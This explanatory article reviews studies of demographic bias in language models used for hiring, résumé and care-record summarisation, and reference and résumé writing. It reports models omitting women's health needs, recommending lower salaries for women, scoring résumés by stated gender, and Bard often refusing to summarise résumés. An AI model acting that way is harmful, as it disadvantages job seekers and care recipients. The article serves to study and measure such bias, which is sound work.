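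The 17.3% figure does not predict results for real job seekers, because all ten models saw the same vacancy and the same rival. Someone who applies to ten employers faces different rivals, and each employer writes its own prompt.

### What if the base model ignores qualifications?

In Wang and colleagues' study, applicants' characteristics explained almost none of the base models' choices. The table gives the weights from the ten matched pairs and the increases calculated from the published estimates.

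| Difference between the candidates | Base | Post-trained | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, not male | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Black, not white | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled, not non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| Better general skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |
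| Better grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| Required technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |

The weights for race and gender grew only a little faster than the weight for education. Being female had about the same effect as 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 in the post-trained ones. The disability penalty grew more slowly than the weight of any qualification, so measured in years of education it fell from 1.6 to 0.9. These conversions are rough because the base models' weights are small and imprecise.

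Randomness alone could produce much of this pattern. The post-trained models chose the woman in 53.2% of otherwise equal pairs. If coin tosses replaced four out of five of their answers, the figure would be:

0.2 × 53.2% + 0.8 × 50% = 50.6%

This matches the base models' figure, as does the 50.5% that the same calculation gives for Black candidates. For disabled candidates it gives 49.6%, but the base models chose them only 49.1% of the time, a larger penalty than this explanation predicts. The calculation shows that a fivefold increase in a demographic weight need not mean that post-training taught the model a new preference, but it doesn't prove that base models have the same preferences obscured by noise.

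An applicant still faces the larger effect, whatever its origin. An employer can't avoid the bias by switching to one of these base models, because a model that chooses almost at random is useless for screening.

Bone and colleagues' results allow a better comparison, because some of their base models did respond to qualifications. In the next table, the skill weight shows how strongly a model favoured the applicant whose skills were more similar to those in the vacancy. With a weight of 2.2, a similarity advantage of 0.05 raises the callback rate by 11 percentage points. The age gap, also in percentage points, is the callback rate of older applicants minus that of younger ones.

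| Model | Skill weight, base | Skill weight, post-trained | Age gap, base | Age gap, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 | 2.96 | −3 | −1 |
| GLM 4 | 2.22 | 3.01 | −6 | −13 |
| Falcon H1 | 1.92 | 3.13 | −4 | −2 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 | 2.37 | −5 | −9 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 | 2.55 | −2 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 | 3.29 | −1 | −2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0 | −5 |
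| Moonlight | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0 | −5 |
| Granite 4 | 0.03 | 2.83 | 0 | −10 |

Post-training widened the age gap in two of the four base models that already responded strongly to skills, and narrowed it in two. It widened the gap in all of the other six. This suggests that the age penalty grows most reliably when post-training also makes a model that was unresponsive to skills able to screen applicants, but ten models are too few to be sure.

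The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 barely responded to applicants' skills, yet they disfavoured Black names by about 7 points. In Granite 4, the gap between Black and white applicants was about 12 points for younger women but only about 2 for younger men. The answer format may have contributed to these gaps. The models had to answer with a name, and a base model may be more likely to write a name that is common in its training text, whoever the better applicant is. Having the models answer "1" or "2" avoids this problem.

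### Evidence that pretraining matters more

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied 32 cognitive biases, most of which have nothing to do with social groups. One is the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing.

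Researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of example answers that developers had used to post-train each one. They trained each base model on both sets, running each combination three times with different random settings. Models trained on the same set should have similar biases if biases come from the example answers, whereas models built on the same base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

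Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by example answers, and 0.014 for random groups. All three scores are low, so even models with the same base differed a good deal. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had post-trained.

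But Itzhak and colleagues compared the original base models directly with their post-trained versions on three tests, and the base models showed hardly any bias. One of the tests measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether prior beliefs distort logical judgements. After post-training, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the example answers, most versions of T5 still had positive scores and most versions of OLMo still had negative ones. This suggests that post-training made the bias visible but that its direction depended largely on the base model.

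This is compatible with the hiring experiments. Wang and colleagues and Bone and colleagues measured how much a model changes during post-training, while Itzhak and colleagues studied why post-trained models differ from one another. A base model could contain a weak tendency that post-training strengthens along with its other tendencies. Consistent with this, all three demographic effects that Wang and colleagues measured had the same direction before and after post-training.

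That account doesn't explain why Gemma 3 and Granite 4 lost most or all of their bias against Black names during post-training, or why Granite 4 acquired a large age gap that its base version didn't have. Itzhak and colleagues' experiment is also limited as evidence about hiring, because OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as pretraining data, and the new training used only example answers, without the later stages that most assistants go through. None of these researchers swapped post-training data between base models and then tested hiring decisions, which would address the question directly.

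A tendency can also remain inside a post-trained model without affecting its choices. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) searched three small post-trained models for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes experts from novices. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the strength of the pattern varied with the applicant's group. Weakening the pattern in Gemma-2-9B cut its hiring rate from 78% to 53%, so the pattern can affect decisions. However, it is an imperfect measure of perceived competence, because in Llama-3-8B the rejected candidates often scored higher on it than the accepted ones.

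### What base models write about people

Employers use models for more than choosing between two candidates, but much less research covers what base models write. The best-known early study is *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), by Sheng, Chang and colleagues. They gave GPT-2, a base model released that year, openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The Black man was known for", and analysed 500 continuations for each group and type of prompt. They ran the same test on an older Google model, which was less biased overall.

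Sheng and colleagues introduced regard, a measure of how favourably a text makes readers see the person it describes. Sentiment, the usual measure, captures only whether the language is positive or negative overall. For example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows high regard for XYZ. The sentence "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is the reverse.

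The difference between sentiment and regard matters most in writing about work. Human ratings of the two correlated at 0.95 for sentences about how people are regarded, but only at 0.70 for sentences about jobs, which often use neutral words for occupations of very different standing. A sentiment test could therefore miss the difference between "supported the payroll team" and "ran the payroll team".

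When GPT-2 wrote about occupations, its text showed negative regard more often for Black people than white people, for women than men, and for gay people than straight people. For the other prompts, men received more negative regard than women. The researchers scored the text with a classifier that they trained on only 212 sentences and that was about 79% accurate, so small differences in the scores mean little.

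More recent work uses the Olmo family. For an earlier Olmo model, *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares how often gendered words appear near 220 occupations in the pretraining text with the gender the model assigns to those occupations. According to *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), the base model exaggerated the associations in the text, and post-training reduced some of the disparities but kept the stereotypes.

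Gadhia and colleagues had four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. One version was the base model, and the others came from the three stages of post-training. The base model received the beginning of a narrative to continue, while the post-trained versions received an instruction to describe the person's competencies, background and daily life.

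When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's text showed slightly higher regard for women than for men, by 0.20 standard deviations, but sentiment did not differ significantly. Regard varied far more by occupation, with teachers, who scored highest, 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics, who scored lowest. Post-training lowered regard for both sexes, but less for women. Some of the overall drop may come from the change of prompt.

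When the prompt didn't specify gender, every stage of post-training made the model more likely to write about a woman. By the last stage, the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. If the base model wrote 40% of the workers in an occupation as women, this increase would raise the share to 68%. The model still almost always wrote carpenters and mechanics as men.

Gadhia and colleagues also searched the example answers from the first stage of post-training, the same collection where Wang and colleagues counted mentions of disability. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither count explains why the model began to write about more women, which is another reason to be careful about explaining the disability penalty by counting examples.

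These narratives are about invented people, so the model could make up any details. A professional summary has to describe a given record, so bias would appear in what the model selects, leaves out or rewords. No published study appears to have tested this in current base models by giving them the same résumé under different names and comparing the summaries. The experiment would be fairly simple, since a résumé followed by the heading "Professional summary" can prompt a base model to write one, and the post-trained version could receive the same text.

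## Does a summary of the same record change with the name on it?

Summaries often change slightly when the name changes, but the changes seldom favour one group consistently. In the largest experiment so far, changing the name had almost no effect on the facts, length or average tone of résumé summaries. The sentence assessing the candidate occasionally changed a lot, but for most of those résumés, the summary also varied when the model was run again with the same name. These experiments cover post-trained models, nearly all from 2024 or earlier.

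### Why a summary is harder to check than a decision

If a model recommends Andrew Torres for interview and rejects Ana Torres, the difference is plain. Two summaries of the same résumé will nearly always differ somewhere, and a researcher has to decide which differences matter. Suppose a model writes this about Andrew:

"An accountant who ran the payroll for 400 staff, cut errors by a third and introduced a new reporting system. Treasurer of a professional society."

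And this about Ana:

"A friendly accountant, active in a professional society, who supported the payroll team and helped introduce a new reporting system."

Ana's summary is five words shorter and sounds warmer. It leaves out the size of the payroll and the drop in errors, mentions the society before her work, and gives her less credit for initiative. Everything in it could still be true, so checking it against the résumé might not reveal a problem.

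*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) separates inclusion bias, in which summaries for two groups contain different information, from linguistic bias, in which they put the same information in different words. Leaving out the 400 staff would be inclusion bias, and replacing "ran" with "supported" would be linguistic bias.

When there are too many summaries to read, researchers score them with software, which may itself be biased. Rickman tested three programs that rate how positive a text is, using pairs of care records that differed only in the person's gender. One program gave the two versions significantly different scores, so Rickman dropped it. The other two passed, but their scores for the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09, so a finding about tone can depend on which program measures it.

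A model can also write a different summary each time it is given the same input. The amount of this variation is called the noise floor. A difference between Ana's summary and Andrew's is evidence that the name affected the summary only if it is larger or more frequent than the differences between repeated summaries of the record under Ana's name.

### Average differences by race and gender

Seshadri and colleagues looked for average differences between groups. They used 1,175 résumés from a public collection and 525 invented ones for 22 professions, which a language model wrote using real résumés as examples. They gave each résumé the surname Williams and a first name typical of white men, white women, Black men or Black women, from a list of 100 names per group. In some versions of the invented résumés, they also added awards, volunteering and clubs to suit the group. For example, Latoya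 Williams mentored for Black Girls Code and Heather Williams for Girls Who Code.

Six models from 2023 and 2024 summarised the résumés: GPT-4o, Command-R, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The instructions asked for 100 or 200 words, in the first or third person, and each model ran at two levels of randomness. The researchers then scored every summary on five measures:

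- reading ease, based on the length of sentences and words
- reading time, based on the number of characters
- polarity, another name for sentiment
- subjectivity, meaning how much opinion the text contains compared with fact
- regard, the measure from Sheng and colleagues' study of GPT-2

For each measure, the researchers used paired t-tests to check whether the difference between the two versions of a résumé, averaged over all résumés, was further from zero than chance would explain. The two racial comparisons (among men and among women), five measures and eight combinations of settings gave 80 tests of race for each model, and there were another 80 for gender. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, since about one in 20 would otherwise be significant by chance.

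Up to 20% of the tests for race found significant differences, compared with at most 3% of those for gender. Mixtral 8x7B averaged about 17% for race, or 13 tests in 80, while Command-R showed no significant racial differences. Smaller models showed some signs of doing worse. Replacing Heather with Adam changes the name as much as replacing it with Latoya, so the low gender result suggests that the racial differences don't come simply from changing the name. They could still partly reflect how rare a name is, if the Black names tested appear less often in training text.

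A significant test shows that an average difference is probably real, but not that it is large. The test statistic is:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

Suppose subjectivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.01 higher on average for one group, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. With n = 100 résumés, t is 0.01 / (0.1 / √100) = 1, which is not significant. With n = 525, t is 2.3, which is significant before any correction for multiple tests. The difference is the same size in both cases, and a recruiter would be unlikely to notice it.

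Seshadri and colleagues write that, in the worst case, the models depict roughly 20% of the candidates who pass the first stage in less preferable ways. Their tests don't support this, because the 20% is a share of tests, each of which compares averages over many résumés, and not a share of candidates. A significant difference in reading time or subjectivity also doesn't establish which group benefits.

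To check that the five measures pick up differences recruiters care about, the researchers showed six HR professionals a total of 200 pairs of summaries, each pair describing one candidate. The summaries differed in whether they included figures, whether they covered only work experience, and whether they stressed the candidate's own contribution or the team's. Four of the six professionals preferred figures, and one preferred none. Three slightly preferred an emphasis on the candidate's own contribution, while one strongly preferred the opposite. All five measures differed significantly between the contrasting styles, so they respond to differences that many recruiters notice. But none of these pairs differed by name, so the check doesn't show that recruiters would notice the differences that names produced.

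The worst-case figure of 20% also comes from résumés in which both the names and the activities differed. A summary that mentions Black Girls Code can reasonably differ from one that mentions Girls Who Code.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of gendered names separately from that of gendered wording in résumés. Models including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek wrote recommendations of up to three sentences from résumés that described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". The recommendations used more words about warmth for women and fewer about initiative. But when the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, these differences were rarely significant, so the models had largely repeated the résumés' wording. The same change still led some models to estimate higher salaries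 for men, so similar descriptions don't guarantee equal treatment.

### Rare but large changes

A paired t-test can miss the effect of a name if a model writes a much better summary for Latoya than for Heather on half the résumés and a much worse one on the other half, because the differences can average to zero. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of this kind in nearly a million summaries.

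They took job histories from anonymised real résumés and filled in the duties from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. This produced 5,118 résumés, each of which they paired with three real job posts. They gave every résumé eight names, one each for men and women with typically white, Black, Hispanic and Asian names. Four models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B, then summarised each combination twice:

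5,118 résumés × 3 posts × 8 names × 2 runs × 4 models = 982,656 summaries

The prompt asked for exactly four sentences, the first three stating facts from the résumé and the fourth explaining how the applicant's experience fitted the job. It also told the models to write "the applicant" and "they" instead of a name or a gendered pronoun. Almost all the summaries (99.6%) left out the first name, and none contained the surname or a gendered pronoun. A recruiter reading one would therefore have almost no clue to the applicant's group, even if the name had affected the text.

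On average, the summaries hardly changed. Average length differed between groups by less than one word, in summaries that averaged 85 to 119 words depending on the model. Average tone differed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The mix of work described in the first three sentences, such as managerial or technical tasks, shifted by less than two percentage points. Many of these differences were statistically significant, as even trivial ones tend to be with so many summaries.

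Nghiem and colleagues checked the facts with a program that estimates the probability that a résumé supports a sentence. For the third sentence, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates across the eight names averaged 0.30 with GPT-4o-mini and between 0.09 and 0.15 with the other models, though most estimates were above the program's cutoff for a supported statement. One researcher read 50 of the most doubtful third sentences and found that 40 were fair paraphrases and only three made unsupported claims.

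This is good evidence that the summaries rarely contained invented facts, but weaker evidence that they included the same facts regardless of the name. A summary can leave out a promotion and still contain only supported statements. The researchers compared the broad kinds of work mentioned, but those categories are too coarse to show whether a particular achievement was omitted.

### Comparing name changes with reruns

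The fourth sentence varied more. Nghiem and colleagues scored it for subjectivity and for agency, the degree to which the wording presents the applicant as taking initiative. A classifier gave each sentence an agency score from 0 to 1.

For each model, they first measured the noise floor by comparing the two runs with the same name. With Gemma, 95% of these pairs differed in agency by less than 0.17, so about 5% differed by more. They then counted how often a change of name exceeded the same threshold:

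ratio = share of name changes above the threshold / share of reruns above the threshold

A ratio of 1 means that changing the name produces large differences no more often than running the model again. Gemma's highest ratio for any two groups was about 1.9, between Asian men's names and white women's names, where 9.6% of its sentences differed by more than 0.17. The highest ratio was 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, but only 1.06 for GPT-4o-mini.

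Gemma's large differences went in both directions. The Asian man's name had the higher agency score in 4.6% of the comparisons and the white woman's in 5.0%, and the average difference was only 0.001. This is instability, where the outcome changes with the name but no group is consistently ahead. If nearly all of the 9.6% had favoured the same group, that would be directional bias, and it would have shown up in the average.

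One of the largest differences came from Llama's summaries of an applicant for a chief executive job. With an Asian woman's name, the fourth sentence mentioned "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board", and a classifier scored it 0.08 for agency. With a Black man's name, it listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" and scored 0.90. Nghiem and colleagues describe this as a shift from capacity to ownership. But "direct staff" is arguably the more active phrase, and many readers would probably see little difference in meaning despite the large gap in scores.

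Large changes were more common for applicants who had held more jobs, and usually less common when the résumé closely matched the job. They were also less common between two names associated with the same race than between names associated with different races. A difference in the names' length had no effect, so Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the contrast between groups matters, rather than the form of the names.

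The design doesn't fully support this conclusion. Everyone in a racial group had the same surname, such as Washington or Yang, so a change of race replaced the whole name while a change of gender replaced only the first name. The experiment also never compared two names from the same group, and swapping one white man's name for another might have produced some of the same instability.

### Do the changes affect a hiring score?

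Nghiem and colleagues next had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma act as hiring managers and rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models scored the full résumé, the evaluative sentence alone, or the whole four-sentence summary. Each test covered 5,000 sets of eight versions that differed only in the name.

The researchers measured how often the name would decide whether an applicant passed. If k of the eight versions reach the pass mark, the flip rate is:

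flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28

Eight names form 28 pairs. If three versions pass and five fail, 3 × 5 = 15 of those pairs contain one pass and one fail, so the flip rate is 15 / 28, or 54%. The rate is zero if all eight get the same result, and is highest, at 57%, when four pass and four fail.

The table gives the average results for Gemma's summaries, with a pass mark of 6.

| Scoring model | What it scored | Sets with scores at least 2 points apart | Flip rate |
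|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Full résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Full résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

An average flip rate of 8.8% means that between 15% and 35% of applicants passed under some names and failed under others. An applicant's flip rate is zero if all eight versions get the same result. Otherwise, it is between 25% (when one version differs from the other seven) and 57% (when the versions split evenly).

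Scores based on full résumés showed directional bias. GPT-4o-mini gave Black and Hispanic women an average of 5.66 and white men 5.50, a small but consistent difference. With the evaluative sentence alone, the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank to 0.04, probably because the scoring model received the name with the résumé but not with the summary.

In an audit that compared group averages, the evaluative sentence would therefore look better, even though individual scores varied more. Suppose Ana scores 7 and Andrew 5 on one résumé, and the scores are reversed on another. Women and men both average 6, but with a pass mark of 6, each résumé passes under one name and fails under the other.

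The results are less worrying because recruiters would normally see the whole summary. The summary's flip rate was lower than the full résumé's when GPT-4o-mini scored them and somewhat higher when Gemma did. The evaluative sentence still had some influence. In the 10% of sets where that sentence's agency varied most, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the whole summary were at least two points apart 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the same applicants' full résumés.

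The flip rates include the noise floor, so it is uncertain how much of this instability comes from names. The evaluative sentences in GPT-4o-mini's own summaries varied hardly more between names than between reruns. Yet when GPT-4o-mini scored those sentences, 13.7% of the sets had scores at least two points apart, almost the same as the 14.0% for Gemma's. If names caused most of the instability, Gemma's sentences should have produced much more of it. Eight summaries under one name might well have received scores nearly as far apart.

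If the differences come from variation between runs rather than from the name, the result would be closer to chance than to discrimination. Nghiem and colleagues argue that arbitrary exclusion is harmful even when no group is consistently worse off, and an applicant who fails because of one run's wording has reason to complain. But removing names would not fix a problem that occurs even when the name stays the same. The simulation also used models in place of recruiters, so it doesn't show how people would react to the same sentences.

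### Using reruns to find unstable summaries

Nghiem and colleagues looked at sets in which at least one change of name moved the evaluative sentence past the threshold. Depending on the model and the measure, between 72% and 88% of these sets also crossed the threshold when the model ran again with the same name, compared with only about 20% of all sets. Names therefore mostly affected summaries that were already unstable, so rerunning the model with the same name may be a practical way to find summaries that a change of name could affect.

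They propose that employers run each summary more than once and send the unstable cases to a person. This is cheap, and the employer doesn't need to know or guess anyone's race or gender.

The check would probably catch fewer cases in practice than these figures suggest. The researchers reran the summary under all eight names and counted the set as unstable if any of the eight pairs differed enough. An employer has only one name per applicant, so a single rerun gives one comparison instead of eight. More reruns would help but would also send more people's summaries for review.

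Reruns can't detect directional bias. A model that always wrote that Andrew ran the payroll and that Ana supported it would pass, because each person's summary would be the same on every run. An employer would still need to change the names to find the bias.

### Which personal details does a summary keep?

An earlier experiment tested details more explicit than a name. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, took 334 résumés for jobs in IT, teaching and construction and added names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of human employers. To some versions they also added a two-year break to look after children, a statement that the applicant was pregnant, or volunteering for a political party. They asked GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard to summarise each résumé and keep the information most important for employment.

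Claude included the pregnancy in 80% to 94% of its summaries, depending on the occupation and the race that the name suggested. GPT-3.5 included it in no more than about 6%. Bard often refused to summarise a résumé. Few applicants would announce a pregnancy on a résumé, and the researchers intended this as a stress test. Still, the results show that employers can't rely on summarising to remove information they shouldn't consider.

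The published figures also suggest that the name affected what GPT-3.5 left out. Its summaries mentioned the childcare break for 45% of applicants with white names and 36% of those with Black names. The difference was in the same direction for men and women in all three occupations. Veldanda and colleagues did not test it, but a difference of 9 percentage points across more than 1,300 summaries is unlikely to be due to chance. It's less clear who would benefit, since a recruiter might hold a childcare break against an applicant but might also distrust an unexplained gap in employment.

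The researchers then asked each model whether the applicant suited the job category, using either the full résumé or that model's own summary. With full résumés, Claude was much less likely to accept suitable women who were pregnant or had taken maternity leave. It also favoured Democrats over Republicans. With summaries, the only significant gap left was in Claude's assessment of pregnant applicants for teaching jobs.

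Claude's summaries usually mentioned the pregnancy, so leaving out sensitive details can't fully explain this improvement. Veldanda and colleagues suggest that a summary makes the relevant information easier for a model to use. They found little bias even among summaries that kept the sensitive detail, which fits this explanation. However, they couldn't examine the models' internal workings to confirm it.

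Veldanda and colleagues detected no bias by race or gender in either version of the task. However, they were looking for large gaps and had only about 100 résumés per occupation, so they would have missed differences as small as those in Nghiem and colleagues' simulation.

### Summaries of care records

Rickman found clearer directional bias outside hiring, in summaries of real records about older people receiving care from a London local authority. English councils use such records to decide how much help someone needs. Rickman used Llama 3 to change the person's gender in a copy of each record, and kept 617 pairs after checking that the sentences still matched. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, giving 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, both from 2024. Gemma 7B is a predecessor of the Gemma 2 model in the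 hiring simulation.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, but Gemma played down women's health needs. Its summaries used 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. The differences in particular words were larger:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| unable | 373 | 276 |
| complex | 167 | 105 |
| disabled | 18 | 1 |
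| despite | 478 | 753 |
| text | 2,726 | 5,042 |

The last row reflects Gemma's tendency to describe the document instead of the person when the record was a woman's. It often began her summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", where the man's summary began with his needs. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's summary mentioned a "complex medical history", while the woman's said that she lived alone in a town house.

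Most of these differences came from omission. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a condition that wasn't in the record. A check for false statements would therefore have missed most of the problem. It would also miss an achievement left out of a résumé summary.

Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone. A positive tone may help someone applying for a job, but it could work against someone applying for care, who needs the summary to describe their difficulties.

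Several things could explain why Rickman found a strong gender effect when Seshadri and colleagues found almost none. The care records contained "Mrs" or "Mr" and repeated pronouns, which are stronger cues than a first name at the top of a résumé. Rickman also counted particular words, and could detect changes that broad measures such as reading ease would miss. The models differed too, and a model that shows little bias on one task may show more on another. Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

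Rickman did not test whether care workers would make different decisions after reading the two versions. Some differences could matter even if they are too rare to be statistically significant. BART used "unwise" 12 times about women and 5 times about men, which could easily be chance. But in one pair, only the woman's summary said that she continued to make unwise decisions about her care, and a care worker might act on that sentence.

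## Do models write about men and women differently in résumés, references and recommendations?

Models tend to invent different qualities for women and men when the prompt gives them little information, as can happen when they write a reference letter, recommend a candidate or draft a résumé from little more than a job title. These tasks leave a model more freedom than summarising a résumé, where it should only select and reword what the record contains. When models comment on a finished résumé, they mostly repeat the gendered wording already there, although some also estimate a higher salary for a man than for a woman with an identically worded résumé.

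### Agentic and communal language

Agentic language describes a person as taking initiative and getting things done, with words such as "decisive" and "led". Communal language describes a person as caring about others and working well with them, with words such as "empathetic" and "helped". "Torres rebuilt the payroll team and set its priorities" is agentic, while "Torres was a caring colleague, always ready to help the payroll team" is communal. Both could be true of the same person, and because both are compliments, a sentiment score might not separate them.

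A recruiter looking for a head of payroll, however, learns from the first sentence that Torres has run a team. The recruiter can't tell this from the second sentence and may assume that she hasn't. For a nursing job, the communal sentence might help her more.

People described men and women differently in references long before language models did. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that human referees describe women in more communal terms and men in more agentic ones. Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* reports research on a related contrast in academic reference letters, between "standout" words, which present a candidate as brilliant, and "grindstone" words, which present one as hard-working and reliable. Candidates whose letters had more standout language were more likely to get a place at a top university, and those with more grindstone language were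 less likely to. This correlation doesn't prove that different adjectives would have led to different jobs, because referees may know things about candidates that the researchers couldn't measure.

### Early studies of letters and invented résumés

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), Wan and colleagues asked ChatGPT and a smaller model, Alpaca, to write reference letters. Some prompts gave only basic details such as a name and gender, while others included a biography. The researchers compared the vocabulary of letters for men and women, and used classifiers to score how formal, positive and agentic the letters were. The letters tended to stress women's personal warmth and men's leadership. The researchers also found that statements the biography didn't support could make the bias worse.

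In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 invent ten résumés for each of 32 names, with four names for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The résumés for women listed less experience. Those for Asian and Hispanic names often included signs of immigration, such as foreign education or English as a second language. These differences in content are more serious than differences in adjectives, because a recruiter who ignored tone would still see a weaker candidate.

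OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so these studies are mainly of historical interest.

### Six models write 35,280 résumés

*Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, examines models that write résumés and then screen them. The researchers used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model in each occupation, and randomly assigned a gender in the prompts (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, 2026).

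The résumés for women more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to predict from the remaining text whether the model had written for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time. The researchers had assigned gender at random, so occupation could not have helped the classifier.

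The 81% figure shows that the difference in wording is systematic, but not that a recruiter would notice it. A classifier can combine many weak clues. Suppose that seven words in a résumé each point to the right gender 65% of the time, independently of one another. A classifier that goes with the majority of them will be right 80% of the time.

Giving the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience reduced the differences in content. This suggests that models use stereotypes partly to fill in missing information, so the differences are most relevant to people who give a résumé-writing tool little more than a job title.

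### Separating the writing from the evaluation

If a model gives women's résumés lower scores, the cause could be the text, the candidate's stated gender or both. Researchers can tell these apart by showing the same text with each gender. The following scores are invented:

| | Presented as a man's | Presented as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80 | 79 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 78 | 77 |

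In ordinary use, each résumé keeps the gender it was written for, so the man scores 80 and the woman 77. This 3-point gap is the sum of two effects. The evaluation effect is the difference across a row, where the text stays the same but the stated gender changes, and it lowers a woman's score by 1 point. The writing effect is the difference down a column, and it accounts for the other 2 points.

The *PNAS* researchers found that models could score the same document differently when the stated gender changed from female to male, and that the models' own earlier wording also affected the scores. A woman could therefore lose out when one model wrote her résumé and again when another assessed it. The scoring bias remained even when the résumés were detailed.

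Averaged over all occupations, the gap between men's and women's scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by a similar amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of screening for the occupations with the fewest women, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through.

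Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who was not involved in the research, said in *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (SMC España, 2026) that this cancelling out explains why earlier studies disagreed. It probably explains some of the disagreement, since a study of engineers and a study of nurses could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But earlier studies also used different models and gave them different tasks.

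Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in Mexico. They created more than 14,000 résumés representative of Mexican workers in six occupational categories, then switched only the name and stated gender. Women's résumés for truck-driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, and men's résumés for nursing or primary teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women's. Because the rest of each résumé stayed the same, these differences come from how the model evaluated the résumés.

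The models in the *PNAS* study also recommended salaries. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the recommended salary was on average 1.6% lower for women than for men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where men earn much more than women, the difference could reach about $186. An applicant who asks a model what salary to request may treat the lower figure as objective and ask for less.

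When a name replaced the explicit statement of gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in the occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 recommended more for women. Results from explicit labels may therefore not hold for names.

The near-zero average is also a recent result. The project began when Elass (2024) registered the plan as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. In December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported in an abstract with the same title, apparently for an earlier version of the study, that models discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated occupations. The overall result may have changed because the later version tested newer models, but the two versions may also have differed in method.

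### Higher salary estimates for men

Keita and colleagues created the candidates for the *PNAS* study from 2,484 anonymised résumés in a public collection. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the jobs, schooling and skills the same.

The versions differed in four identity cues: the name and honorific, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and some gendered descriptors. These descriptors included an adjective, a leadership phrase and a sentence about colleagues. One woman's version, for example, called her "understanding" and a "people manager", while the man's called him "technical" and a "technical lead". The affiliation clause was the same for men and women within each group, so it can't explain a gender gap.

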